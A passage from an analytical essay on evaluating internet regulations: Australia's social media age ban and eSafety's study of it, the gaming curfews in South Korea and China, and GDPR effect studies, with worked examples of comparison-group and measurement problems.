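Bursztyn and colleagues argue that adherence will probably fall, because the value of a social network depends on who else is on it. In a second survey, of 328 Australians aged 13 to 18, those aged 14 and 15 believed about 30% of their peers had stopped using the platforms. On average, they said 68% would have to stop before they stopped too.

Suppose 27% of teenagers stay off. Some are content to be in a minority of that size, but others are not and go back. Their return lowers the share staying off, which prompts a few more to go back, until the only teenagers still off are those who don't mind how small the minority has become. The paper estimates that the share would settle at about 15%. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. When the researchers asked teenagers who were staying off what they would do if only a third of their peers did the same, 42% said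 they would go back. The other 58% of that 27% make up about 16% of all teenagers.

The prediction rests on what a few dozen teenagers said they would do in a hypothetical situation. It also assumes that teenagers can choose whether to stay off, which would not be true if platforms reliably closed under-16s' accounts. The paper acknowledges that stricter age checks could change the result. In the main survey, 64% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account removed, so the law had barely affected most of them.

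Teenagers were more likely to use the platforms if they thought more of their friends did. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought that more of their five closest friends still used the platforms, 80.9% used them, compared with 36.5% of the rest. This could be because of peer pressure, because similar people become friends, or because teenagers assume their friends behave as they do. According to the paper, its data cannot distinguish these explanations.

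The paper also concludes that the social environment has "barely moved", but it has no survey from before the ban to compare with. eSafety has one, and in its data the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. The share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Beliefs about what others do have changed considerably more than behaviour has. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right that such beliefs drive adherence, this is a point in the law's favour.

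### The two-year evaluation and its theory of change

The three-month survey is part of a larger study. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to survey 4,121 children, aged 10 to 16 at the start, and one parent of each child five times over two years. The plan also includes phone tracking, government records and interviews.

eSafety organises the study around a theory of change, which is an explicit account of how a policy is supposed to produce its benefits. Platforms check ages, remove accounts and prevent new ones. Children then spend less time on the platforms and meet less harmful content and fewer hostile strangers. They sleep better and see more of their friends in person, and eventually their mental health improves. Each step has assumptions attached, for example that platforms comply, that children have something better to do, and that parents have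 the time to help.

At three months, children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing were all much the same as before, and 65.4% said the law had had no impact on them. Most children who had accounts kept them, so the survey could not test how much harm social media does. According to the theory, the benefits should appear only after the accounts are gone.

eSafety could use the same reasoning to blame any lack of improvement in wellbeing on poor compliance by platforms. To prevent this, it would have to say in advance how far account holding must fall, and how much time must then pass, before a lack of improvement counts against the theory. Its published summary of the theory gives an order of events but neither of these thresholds.

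### Shrinking samples

Based on similar studies, eSafety expects about half of the participants to drop out at each survey. It plans for 450 to 560 pairs in the last survey, at the end of 2027. By then only children who were 10 to 13 at the start will still be under 16, so the law would still cover perhaps 300 of the children in the study.

The bigger danger is that some kinds of children are more likely than others to drop out of the survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 children stay off social media and 700 don't, and nobody changes. If 60% of the first group answer the next survey but only 40% of the second do, it will include 180 who stay off and 280 who don't, and the share staying off will seem to have risen from 30% to 39%. eSafety's three-month results avoid this error by comparing only children who answered both surveys, but those children may still differ from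 the ones who dropped out.

eSafety offered phone tracking to 3,036 families so that it would not have to rely on what children say. Of these families, 940 agreed, but 318 children installed the software, and only 127 were still taking part by the end of May 2026. Children who let a regulator's contractor monitor their phones probably have less to hide than other children. The software also records apps but not websites, so a child who loses her TikTok account and watches in a browser instead appears in the data to have stopped using TikTok. eSafety accepted this limit to protect privacy. It will invite more children to join, but it will have no tracking data for them from before the ban.

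eSafety also plans to link survey answers to official records. It obtained the necessary permission for 443 children's school test results and for 283 children's records of medical services and prescriptions. These don't depend on memory, but they measure treatment more than illness. If more children see a psychologist, the law may have made them unhappier, or parents may have become more alert. The numbers are small as well. If one child in ten uses a mental health service in a year, 283 records would contain about 28 such children, and even a fall of a quarter would mean only seven fewer.

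### No children outside the law

eSafety acknowledges that its study has no comparison group. It expects to find out whether changes are consistent with the law having contributed to them, and is less confident of showing that the law caused them.

As a partial remedy, it plans to compare children who adhere to the restrictions with those who don't. But these children differ in other ways. In the second survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, teenagers who still used the platforms had about twice as many Instagram followers, on average, as those who did not. Suppose the ban affects nobody's wellbeing, but over a year the sociable teenagers who get round it lose four points on a wellbeing scale and the quieter ones who stay off lose one. The comparison would then make the ban appear to have a benefit of three points.

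Causation can also run the other way, since a child who becomes unhappy may give up social media or return to it for company. Comparing adherent with non-adherent children also misses any benefit the two groups share. Supporters of the ban hope it will ease the pressure on everyone, and in the three-month survey fewer parents felt pressured to allow what other parents allowed (17.3%, down from 22.6%). If that helps all families equally, the comparison won't show the benefit.

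A fairer comparison might be between children who lost their accounts after a platform checked their age and those who kept them because the software wrongly estimated that they were 16. Luck partly determined which children kept their accounts, although children who look older may differ in other ways too. Researchers could also compare children on either side of the age limit, a method explained in the part on gaming limits in South Korea and China.

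eSafety calls the lack of a comparison group a common difficulty with nationwide measures. Within Australia that is true, but it could have put the same questions to children in New Zealand, for instance, before and after December 2025. Bursztyn and colleagues did survey Americans, but only after the ban had begun, so they can measure the gap between the two countries without knowing whether it had widened.

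### A regulator evaluating the law it enforces

eSafety pays for the evaluation, leads it and analyses much of the data, while also being responsible for making platforms comply. When its report blames "platform inaction" for the surviving accounts, it does so as an interested party. Slow enforcement by eSafety could explain the same result, and the survey was not designed to examine that.

Several safeguards reduce the risk. Stanford University's Social Media Lab is the lead academic partner, and an advisory group of 11 outside experts comments on the design and reviews the reports. eSafety's researchers work in a separate division from the staff who enforce the law. The participating universities may analyse the data and publish their findings without eSafety's approval, though eSafety can check their manuscripts for factual errors and confidential material. eSafety has also published the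 study's protocol online, so outsiders can see which outcomes it chose beforehand.

The main weakness is that only researchers named in the ethics application can use the data, so others cannot rerun the analysis. eSafety also intends to adjust its enforcement of the law as results come in. This is sensible for a regulator, but it means the early and late surveys will measure different versions of the policy.

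Two of the independent researchers also have a financial interest. Bursztyn founded and runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, Duckworth advises it, and both own shares in it. Their paper reports that 72% of under-16s would prefer an app for limiting their own use to a ban, and it recommends considering tools that cap time. It states that the company had no role in the research. Its main findings on adherence agree with those of eSafety, which has the opposite interest in how the law looks, so neither is likely to be badly distorted on that point.

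### What can be judged before 2028

The evidence is already good enough to show that compliance was poor in the first months. Most children who had accounts kept them, and many had never had to prove their age. The government responded to the three-month figures by comparing the law to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A law can be useful even if some people don't obey it, but to show that this one is, the government would need evidence that harm is lower than it would have been without the law. The surveys so far can't provide that evidence.

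eSafety scheduled a larger survey for June and July 2026, including the first detailed questions about online harms since the ban, but does not appear to have published the results by early December. A twelve-month survey was due in November and December. The next results should at least show whether adherence is rising or falling. If eSafety's pressure on platforms is working, account holding should have fallen further. Under Bursztyn and colleagues' theory, use will have gradually risen again unless the age checks improved.

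Evidence of the effect on mental health will take longer. The final survey is due at the end of 2027 and the full report in early 2028. A government review of the law should already be under way by then, since eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* gives 2027 as the review's starting date. Some of the benefits predicted in the theory of change would take five to ten years to appear, well after the study ends.

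A court ruling could provide better evidence sooner. Australia's highest court heard Reddit's challenge to the law in November 2026. If it struck the law down and platforms let children have accounts again, researchers could see whether the changes reversed, as they could when ChatGPT returned to Italy.

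## Limits on children's gaming time in South Korea and China

Australia's evaluation has no comparison group of children outside the law, but any age limit leaves a natural one, the teenagers slightly too old for it. South Korea and China limited children's online gaming years before Australia acted on social media, and several researchers have compared players on either side of those age limits. Two teams also had logs of play, so they did not have to rely on players' own reports.

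### What the rules required

| | South Korea | China, first limit | China, second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2011 to December 2021 | from November 2019 | from September 2021 |
| Age group | under 16 | under 18 | under 18 |
| Rule | no online games between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.5 hours a day (3 on public holidays), none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. | only 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays |

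All three rules bind game companies, not children. South Korea's government wanted children to sleep more and worried about game addiction (Bahk, 2021, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*). Its curfew covered computer games but not mobile ones. In China, players register with an identity document and the game logs minors out when their time is up, according to Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China*, an undated working paper. Wang also cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors had used a parent's account to get around the limits.

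### A few minutes less internet, for two years

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey of South Korean teenagers from 2011 to 2015 to compare 142,329 respondents aged 15 or below, whom the curfew covered, with 101,628 aged 16 or above. The table gives the paper's difference-in-differences estimates, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from its p-values.

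| Year | Effect on daily internet use | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 minutes | −5.8 to −1.5 |
| 2013 | −3.2 minutes | −5.7 to −0.7 |
| 2014 | −1.1 minutes | −3.7 to +1.4 |
| 2015 | +2.2 minutes | −0.5 to +4.9 |

The curfew had no detectable effect on sleep or internet addiction. Even in 2014, the sample was large enough to rule out a fall in internet use of more than about four minutes a day. Korean surveys can also detect changes in sleep caused by a policy. Yang and Choi (2019), in *The effect of delaying school start time on adolescents' time use*, found that a later school start gave students 16 more minutes of sleep on weekdays.

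A small average fall can come from a large effect on a few children. If one child in twenty used to play after midnight and the curfew stopped all of them, an average fall of 3.6 minutes would mean each of them lost more than an hour. The survey measured all internet use, not only gaming, so a child who switched from a game to videos at midnight would show no change.

The fading effect is harder to interpret, because the comparison covers everyone on each side of the age cutoff, from young teenagers to those about to leave school. If smartphones reached older teenagers before younger ones, younger teenagers' internet use would have caught up in those years with or without a curfew. The data include at most one survey from before the law, so nobody can check whether internet use in the two groups had been changing in parallel. The comparison group also changed, because by 2015 everyone aged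 16 to 18 had spent at least a year under the curfew when they were younger. If the curfew had shaped their habits, the two groups would have looked more alike.

### The age cut-off, step by step

Comparing only teenagers close to the age limit removes much of this difficulty. Economists call the method regression discontinuity. For the Korean curfew it would work like this:

1. Record each teenager's date of birth and how long they play between midnight and 6 a.m. over a few weeks.
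2. Keep only those within, say, six months of their 16th birthday.
3. Draw a line showing how play changes with exact age among those under 16, and a separate line for those over 16.
4. Extend both lines to the birthday itself. The gap between them is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat the exercise at 15 and 17, and in a year before the law. A gap there would mean that something other than the curfew produces gaps.

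Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly late-night play rises by 4 minutes with each year of age, and that the curfew cuts it by 10 minutes for everyone it covers.

| Age | Weekly late-night play without the curfew | With the curfew |
|---|---|---|
| 14½ | 18 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Just under 16 | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Just over 16 | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 17½ | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

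Comparing the average 13- to 15-year-old with the average 16- to 18-year-old would show a gap of 22 minutes, of which 12 come from age alone. The gap at the 16th birthday is 10 minutes, which is the true effect of the law. Measuring the gap at the birthday assumes only that, without the law, play would have changed smoothly as teenagers passed 16. But it measures the effect only for people of about that age. An 11-year-old with stricter parents and fewer gaming friends might respond quite differently.

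*Protecting Consumers from Themselves* (Jo, Sunder and colleagues, 2020) combined this design with difference-in-differences, using individual Korean players' records of game use and spending. The curfew reduced play on average, but the reduction was smaller for heavy gamers, and the very heaviest played more. Spending hardly changed. Since the government was worried about addiction, the average is the wrong figure to judge the law by, and the increase among the heaviest players counts against it. Another Korean evaluation, *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown*, found that neither the curfew nor a separate scheme of limits chosen by families affected how long young people played.

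### Birthdays, borrowed accounts and friends

Wang's study of China's 2021 limit has most of the problems that can undermine an age comparison. It uses a national household survey from 2020 and 2022 to compare high-school students aged 16 and 17 with those aged 18 and 19. The younger group's internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day relative to the older group's, from an average of 259 minutes. The share who played games at all fell by 10 or 11 percentage points from 58%, and the share who played daily fell by 8 or 9 points from 24%. Study time, grades and health did not measurably improve.

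The estimated 56-minute fall in daily internet use looks too large. Wang calculates that a typical student who obeyed the new limit would have cut gaming by 48 minutes a day, from 1.23 hours to 0.43. Total internet use apparently fell by more than that, even though four in ten students did not play games and Wang found no clear fall in short-video viewing or online study. The pandemic disrupted both survey years and may account for some of the difference. Students may also have become less willing to admit to screen time. Even if the estimates are accurate, roughly 15% of minors still played every day, which the rule forbids.

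The public version of this survey gives age only in whole years. A student listed as 17 may have just turned 17 or be about to turn 18, so an analyst can't compare students just under 18 with those just over 18. Wang therefore also used exact birth dates for 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou, who sat a practice exam in January 2022.

Grades respond slowly, so exam results would not drop suddenly when students turn 18. A student who turned 18 before September had more than four months of unrestricted gaming before the exam, one who turned 18 in December had a few weeks, and one who was still 17 had none. Wang therefore looked for a bend in the relationship between age and scores instead of a jump, using a variant called a regression kink. Wang found no robust effect overall, though scores fell slightly with more unrestricted time among students on the academic track and in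 areas with good internet coverage. Older students in a school year may also have started school late or repeated a year, which could produce a bend even if gaming had no effect.

Borrowed accounts distort game records more than they distort surveys. If a 14-year-old plays on his mother's account, the records show that he stopped playing and she started. An analyst who compares play by registered age would then overstate the effect of the limit. False birth dates have a similar effect, and one sign of them is a cluster of accounts with registered ages just above the cutoff.

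The influence of friends biases the estimate the other way. Many popular games need a team, and an 18-year-old whose 17-year-old classmates have to log off may stop playing too. Wang found signs of this in boarding schools. Relative to 19-year-olds, daily gaming there fell by 26 percentage points among 17-year-olds and by 18 points among 18-year-olds, whom the rule did not cover. Comparing 17-year-olds only with 18-year-olds would give an effect of about 8 points, less than a third of the 17-year-olds' fall. Across all schools, the change among 18-year-olds was small enough to be due to chance.

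### Seven billion hours of logged play

Researchers can avoid relying on unreliable answers by recording what people do. A review that Wang cites found a correlation of only about 0.38 between the device use people report and the use their devices log, so one explains about a seventh of the variation in the other. If the errors are random, they only make estimates less precise. But a gaming limit can change the answers themselves, a reporting bias that logs avoid. For example, a teenager who admitted to playing every day in 2020 may not admit it once it is against the rules.

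In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analyzed anonymous records of 7.04 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the November 2019 limit to 11 weeks after it. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of player profiles that met this definition in a given week rose from 0.77% before the limit to 0.88% after it.

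Zendle and colleagues do not conclude that the limit backfired. Heavy play rose more over the same weeks in countries such as Belgium, Poland and Sweden, and a comparison with other East Asian players found no significant difference. Average play also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Players did not rush to open new accounts, as they might have done to escape the limit.

The logs do not include ages, however, which weakens the result more than the paper acknowledges. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share in Unity's data was similar and every minor in China had stopped playing, total play would have fallen by 6.4%, less than the 7% by which average play rose. Ordinary changes in how much adults played could therefore have hidden a complete success.

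The team had also decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds of heavy play would matter in practice. The equivalent decrease is a halving of the odds, which the limit could have achieved only if minors made up at least half of all heavy players. Their share was presumably higher before the limit than the 6.4% Tencent measured afterwards, but it is unlikely to have been close to half.

The researchers acknowledge that a fall among minors could be hidden in the data, but they still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their extra check on the stricter 2021 limit gives a reason to doubt this. The 11 weeks before 1 September 2021 included most of the school summer holidays, so minors should have played less afterwards even without a new rule. Yet average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours. Adults evidently account for most of the play in these logs,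 so the logs are weak evidence about children.

Unity's data also cover only part of the market, mostly mobile games, many of them from small studios. Tencent says it enforces the limits, but small studios may not. Minors shut out of big games may have moved to small ones, much as some American viewers moved to adult sites that ignored the age-check laws. That would raise play in Unity's data even if children's total play had fallen. The study is good evidence that heavy gaming as a whole did not drop in these games, but it is weak evidence of how the limit affected minors.

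### "Basically solved"

In November 2022 a Chinese industry report said gaming addiction among minors had been "basically solved". Its main evidence was that more than 75% of young players now played for less than three hours a week. It also said companies' anti-addiction systems covered over 90% of underage players (Taipei Times, 2022).

The report's lead author was the China Game Industry Group Committee, which is affiliated with the regulator that licenses online games (Euronews, 2022). A research institute and the data firm CNG (also known as Gamma Data) contributed. The report drew on family interviews and several thousand questionnaires, according to Li's *Over 70% of Chinese Minors Play Games for Less Than 3 Hours* (2022). The regulator had an interest in showing that its rule worked. Game companies also stood to benefit, since the finding might persuade Beijing to ease up on them,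 according to Feng's *Chinese industry body declares initial victory*. Australia's regulator was also evaluating its own law, but it published figures that embarrassed it.

The 75% is much less impressive compared with the share before the limit. In CNG's own figures, which Wang quotes, the share of minors playing under three hours a week rose from 67.8% before the 2021 limit took full effect to 75.5% afterwards. Nearly a quarter of minors still played for longer than the rule permits in an ordinary week. Without a comparison group, even the rise of about eight points may not be due to the limit.

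Playing for less than three hours a week is also a measure of use rather than of harms such as addiction, since someone can play little and still be miserable about it, or play a lot without trouble. The 90% figure measures companies' compliance, and the systems included in it may not detect a child using a grandparent's account.

Some independent evidence suggests that play fell. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, studied rural teenagers under both Chinese limits and, according to Wang's summary, found a substantial decline in weekly smartphone gaming. Together with Wang's own survey, this makes it likely that the 2021 limit reduced minors' gaming somewhat, but no study has shown that it reduced addiction.

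### A repeal that owed little to the evaluations

On 11 November 2021, South Korea's parliament voted to abolish the curfew, which ended on 1 January 2022. Bahk reported that the ministries justified this by saying that children had moved to mobile games, videos and social media, and that the state should respect their right to decide for themselves. The reasons Bahk reported did not include the findings of the two most detailed evaluations, which had appeared in 2018 and 2020.

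A dispute over Minecraft prompted the decision to repeal the curfew. Microsoft, which owns the game, moved its players to a new account system and chose to apply the curfew rules to Korean users under 16, which reopened the debate (Han, *Ministry of Gender Equality and Family "Supporting National Assembly Discussion*). Teenagers who could no longer buy the game petitioned the president's office. The Korea Economic Institute's *Arguments for Individual Choice Gains Traction* attributes the repeal to a shift in the debate from the industry's interests to young people's rights.

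The law did not require anyone to check how the curfew affected sleep or addiction. KLRI's *Youth Protection Act* (2014), an English translation of the statute, shows that a minister had to review every two years whether the curfew covered the right games. Despite this requirement, the curfew still did not cover mobile games ten years later, which the ministries gave as their main reason for repealing it.

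The survey data that Choi and colleagues used could have shown by 2013 that the curfew's effect was only a few minutes a day, and by 2016 that it had faded. But their paper came out in 2018, four years after South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the curfew. In China, a stricter limit had been in force for almost two years by the time Zendle and colleagues published their study of the 2019 limit.

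The repeal also created a second chance to test the curfew. If the curfew had been reducing late-night play, the gap in that play between players just under and just over 16 should have disappeared in January 2022. Zendle and colleagues suggested studying the repeal, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

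## The European Union's data protection law

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits what websites may record about their visitors, and many studies of its effects rely on those records. This makes it harder to compare behavior before and after the law than it was with the Chinese game logs, which recorded play in the same way before and after the limits on minors.

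### What changed in May 2018

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The law restricts what organisations may do with personal data, which includes IP addresses and cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. It does not bar anyone from using a website. An organisation needs a legal basis to use personal data, often the person's consent, and a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. People can ask to see, correct or delete the data a company holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and can apply to foreign firms that serve EU residents. Italy's Garante was enforcing this law when it acted against ChatGPT.

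Few internet rules have attracted as much research as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the field, Johnson (2023) explains that economists had long predicted that privacy rules would harm competition and innovation, and the GDPR let them test this on a whole economy. The GDPR also became a model for other governments. By early 2023, 162 countries had data privacy laws, 42 more than in 2017.

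### Fewer visits, or fewer recorded visits

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 firms that use Adobe Analytics, a service that counts a website's visitors and sales. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each firm's page views and online revenue from EU visitors after the law took effect on 25 May 2018 with the change at the same firm over the same weeks of 2017. Recorded page views and recorded revenue both fell by about 12%. When they repeated the analysis with eight earlier dates in 2018 as the law's supposed start, they found only small increases.

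The 12% can't be read as lost business, because the law also let visitors refuse to be recorded. In an early presentation, *The online impact of privacy regulation* (2019), the researchers broke the problem into two parts:

recorded page views = actual page views × share recorded

The count of page views would fall by 12% if 12% of them disappeared and the sites recorded all the rest. It would fall by the same amount if browsing stayed the same but visitors responsible for 12% of page views refused to be recorded. The first drop would be an economic loss, while the second would come from people using a choice the law was meant to give them.

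Goldberg and colleagues found that the average recorded visit included more pages after the law than before, which suggests that many of the missing visits came from people who look at few pages and refused consent. The researchers did not know how many pages those people viewed, but every visit includes at least one, which limits how much of the fall could be real.

The study's online appendix gives the example of a made-up site. Before the law, the site records 900 visits of 4 pages each, or 3,600 page views. Afterwards, it records 600 visits of 5 pages each, or 3,000 page views.

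At one extreme, nobody has left and the real loss is zero. The 300 missing visits all come from people who refused consent, and at two page views per visit, they account for the 600 missing page views.

At the other extreme, as many people as possible have left. This happens if those who refuse view only one page per visit. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The old average of 4 pages must be a mix of visits of 1 page and visits of 5 pages. That requires a quarter of the visits to be short ones (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4).
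2. So 225 of the original 900 visits came from people who would refuse, and 675 from people who would consent.
3. The site now records only 600 visits by consenting people, so 75 of the 675, or one in nine, have really stopped.
4. If people who would refuse left at the same rate, 25 of their 225 visits stopped too.
5. The real loss is 75 × 5 + 25 × 1 = 400 page views. The other 200 still happen, unrecorded.

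| | Nobody left | As many left as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Page views really lost | 0 | 400 |
| Page views that continued unrecorded | 600 | 200 |
| Fall in the site's own count | 600 (17%) | 600 (17%) |
| Real fall | 0% | 11% |

With the real data, Goldberg's summary in SIEPR's *Balancing act* (2023), a policy brief from a Stanford University institute, puts the share of people who refused between 0.6% and 11.7%. The highest figure would explain practically the whole 12% fall, while the lowest would mean that nearly all of the fall was real. Goldberg had given a range of 4% to 15% in Marketing Science Institute's *How the GDPR Impacted Firms’ Online Visibility and Revenues* (2021), an interview about an earlier draft, so the estimate changed as the method developed.

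Even the upper limit on the real loss depends on the assumption that people who left would have viewed as many pages as similar people who stayed. If the law mainly drove away casual visitors, the average recorded visit would lengthen without anyone refusing consent. On the made-up site, all 600 page views could then be a real loss.

Goldberg and colleagues compared visitors by how they arrived to show that at least some of the loss was real. Sites need personal data to target adverts, so the law should have reduced visits from adverts more than visits by people who typed in the address. The estimates in the paper's appendix imply that recorded page views fell by about 26% for visitors who came through display adverts and about 9% for those who came directly. People who click on adverts probably don't refuse consent much more often than others, so most of the 17-point difference should be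 real. But adverts bring in only a small share of visitors, so the minimum real loss is roughly half a per cent of all page views. Visits through marketing emails, which also depend on personal data, fell by about 10%, hardly more than direct visits.

The researchers also checked whether consent pop-ups had annoyed people into leaving. Before the law, 42% of visits ended after a single page, and that share did not measurably change afterward.

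Other traffic data may also leave out visitors who refused tracking. Johnson's review cites studies that put the fall in visits to EU sites at 5% to 15%, using estimates from Similarweb, which also supplies Ofcom's figures on adult sites. Similarweb bases its estimates partly on websites' own counts, which omit those visitors. A volunteer panel like Comscore's avoids this problem. One such panel showed that EU users searched more after the law than people elsewhere did. The volunteers presumably care less about privacy than most people, but the law did not change what the researchers could see of them.

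### Travellers who opted out

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses records from a company that tracks visitors to many travel websites and shows them offers. It compares EU sites with sites in other northern countries, where people book holidays at similar times of year. After the law took effect, the company observed 12.5% fewer consumers on the EU sites. Those who remained were about 8% more trackable, according to MIT Sloan, the business school of Salz's university. They were also worth more to advertisers, which made up for part of the company's loss.

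The 12.5% is a fall in the number of browser identities, and one person can have several. Before the law, someone who disliked tracking could delete their cookies, and the company would then take them for a new customer. Aridor and colleagues think that many such people switched to refusing consent. Suppose 75 people use a site and five of them delete their cookies halfway through the year. The company counts 70 + 10 = 80 consumers. If those five refuse consent instead, it counts 70, a fall of 12.5%, although only 6.7% of the people have opted out. The average history also becomes about 7% longer, because the ten half-length records are gone. The remaining customers therefore look more trackable, by nearly as much as in the real data, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

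The gain in privacy is also uneven. The company's records of people who consent are now cleaner, which makes those people easier to predict. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022) found that in many cases advertising companies still collected and shared the data of people who refused.

### When the comparison group follows the law too

Goldberg and colleagues compared each site with its own previous year because they did not trust a comparison with visitors from outside Europe. The law can affect those visitors too, since a firm that rewrites its systems for EU customers often finds it cheaper to treat everyone the same way. This common spillover is called the Brussels effect.

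The researchers did try North American visitors to the same sites as a check, and the result shows how much the choice matters.

| Change in recorded page views after May 2018, relative to 2017 | |
|---|---|
| EU visitors | −11.7% |
| North American visitors to the same sites | about −6.5% |
| Estimated effect if North Americans are the comparison group | −5.4% |

If North American page views fell because firms applied EU rules there, the law reduced EU visitors' page views by 11.7%, and the comparison with North America hides more than half of that effect. If they fell because of something else that happened to websites in 2018, the effect was only 5.4%. The page views are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to decide from other evidence. The researchers favour the first explanation, which is consistent with most of the firms in their sample being large and operating worldwide. The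 revenue figures fit it less well, because recorded revenue from North American visitors did not measurably fall. With a synthetic control built from the 2017 figures, EU visitors' page views fell by 8.7%, but revenue from them fell by 1.4%, which could easily be chance.

If the rule pushes the comparison group the same way as the restricted group, the estimate is too close to zero, and if it pushes them in opposite directions, the estimate is too large. In a study Johnson describes, Jia, Jin and Wagman found 26% fewer venture capital deals for EU technology firms after the law than would be expected from deals elsewhere, mainly in the US. That estimate could be biased in either direction. If investors moved money from Europe to the US, 26% is too high, because each deal that moved counts as both a European loss and an American gain. If investors became warier of data businesses everywhere,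 26% is too low.

Spillover distorts the estimate of the law's effect, but it can also be a real benefit. Johnson cites a study in which researchers visited websites as an American user would and found that sites aimed at Europeans shared less data about Americans too. An evaluation that uses Americans as its comparison group would subtract this gain from the law's estimated effect.

Without an untreated group, researchers can instead compare places where the law applies more or less strongly. Goldberg and colleagues used a 2008 survey of how strict companies considered their national data regulator. Recorded page views fell further in countries with stricter regulators, by about five percentage points for each standard deviation of strictness, or about four after adjusting for national income. This comparison links the fall to the law more firmly, but it can't separate refusals of tracking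 from lost visits, since a strict regulator could increase both.

### Vendors that left and came back

Most websites load services such as advertising and visitor counting from outside companies, called vendors, which often receive data about the site's visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used, connecting through a VPN to appear to be in France. In the week after enforcement began, vendor use was 15% lower.

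The market also became 17% more concentrated, as measured by the sum of the squares of vendors' market shares. Sites that dropped vendors tended to keep the big ones. Google's share rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, according to SIEPR. Since the whole market had shrunk by 15%, Google's presence on websites still fell by roughly 6% (31.9% of 85 is about 27, down from 28.8). Both critics who say the law strengthened Google against its rivals and supporters who say it reduced Google's tracking can therefore cite this study.

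By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, though Johnson and colleagues found that they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had examined most closely. An evaluator who stopped in June 2018 would have reported that the law cut data sharing and harmed competition, while one who compared December with May would have reported neither effect.

Measuring later can make the law's effect harder to separate from industry growth. Suppose sites had 100 vendor connections in May, 85 in June and 100 in December. The law had no lasting effect if the number would have stayed at 100 without it, but it was still reducing vendor use by 9% if industry growth would have raised the number to 110. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the rebound came from growth. They therefore put most trust in the change over the first few weeks,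 when there was little time for anything else to change. But a government would usually care more about the long-run effect, which is harder to identify.

Weak enforcement probably explains part of the rebound. Regulators complained repeatedly about online advertising but issued no fines to that industry until the end of 2020. Sites in countries with less strict regulators restored their vendors sooner. Vendor use fell and concentration rose again on two later occasions, when the industry changed its consent system in autumn 2020 and when a French enforcement deadline passed in April 2021. These repeated results make it much more likely that the law caused the 2018 changes, and they suggest that the effect depends on whether sites expect a penalty.

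Other effects grew with time. Demirer and co-authors, whose work Johnson's review discusses, compared EU and US companies that use Microsoft's cloud computing service. The law's effect was modest at first, but in its second year EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the same trend as US firms. Goldberg and colleagues' estimate also rises, from 12% to about 16%, when they leave out the four weeks on either side of the deadline, perhaps because some sites complied late. An evaluation of the law's first month would have overstated its lasting effect on website vendors and understated its effect on data storage.

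### Apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the removal of about a third of available apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Using an economic model of how people choose apps, they estimated that in the long run the law reduced both app use and the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

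The study compares the periods before and after the law, with no unaffected group of apps, so its estimates may include the effects of other changes in the Play Store in 2018. A survey of German app developers partly makes up for this. The estimated one-third loss to users also depends on the model's assumptions about apps that were never built.

Counting apps has the same drawback as counting adult websites, where an obscure site counts as much as Pornhub. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and their developers had not updated them for a long time, so removing a third of apps may have removed a tiny share of use. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by NBER, the research organisation that published the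 paper. It also reports that apps became less intrusive, as the law intended, but the estimated loss to users does not include this benefit.

### Costs are easier to count

That omission is typical. The Marketing Science Institute, a US research body funded by companies, noted in a 2023 summary that there was much research on the law's unintended consequences but very little on the intended ones. Johnson, who has co-written several of the main studies, concedes in his review that the field may have neglected the benefits.

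The main reason is that companies keep accounts of revenue, investors announce deals and app stores list their products, but nobody records the data that a company decided not to collect or the fraud that did not happen as a result. Some of the obvious measures are also misleading. The law should reduce data breaches, but it also requires companies to report them within 72 hours, so known breaches could rise while actual breaches fell. Reports of abuse have the same problem, as the next part explains.

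The direct evidence on benefits is thin and mixed. Annual surveys of Norwegian university students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in privacy awareness or in the sense of control over personal data. Another study asked Polish students, before enforcement began, how much they would pay for four of the new rights, and arrived at €6.50 per person per month. If each of the EU's roughly 400 million adults at the time valued the rights that highly, the total would be about €31 billion a year. For comparison, a 2017 industry estimate put compliance costs for the world's 500 largest companies at $7.8 billion.

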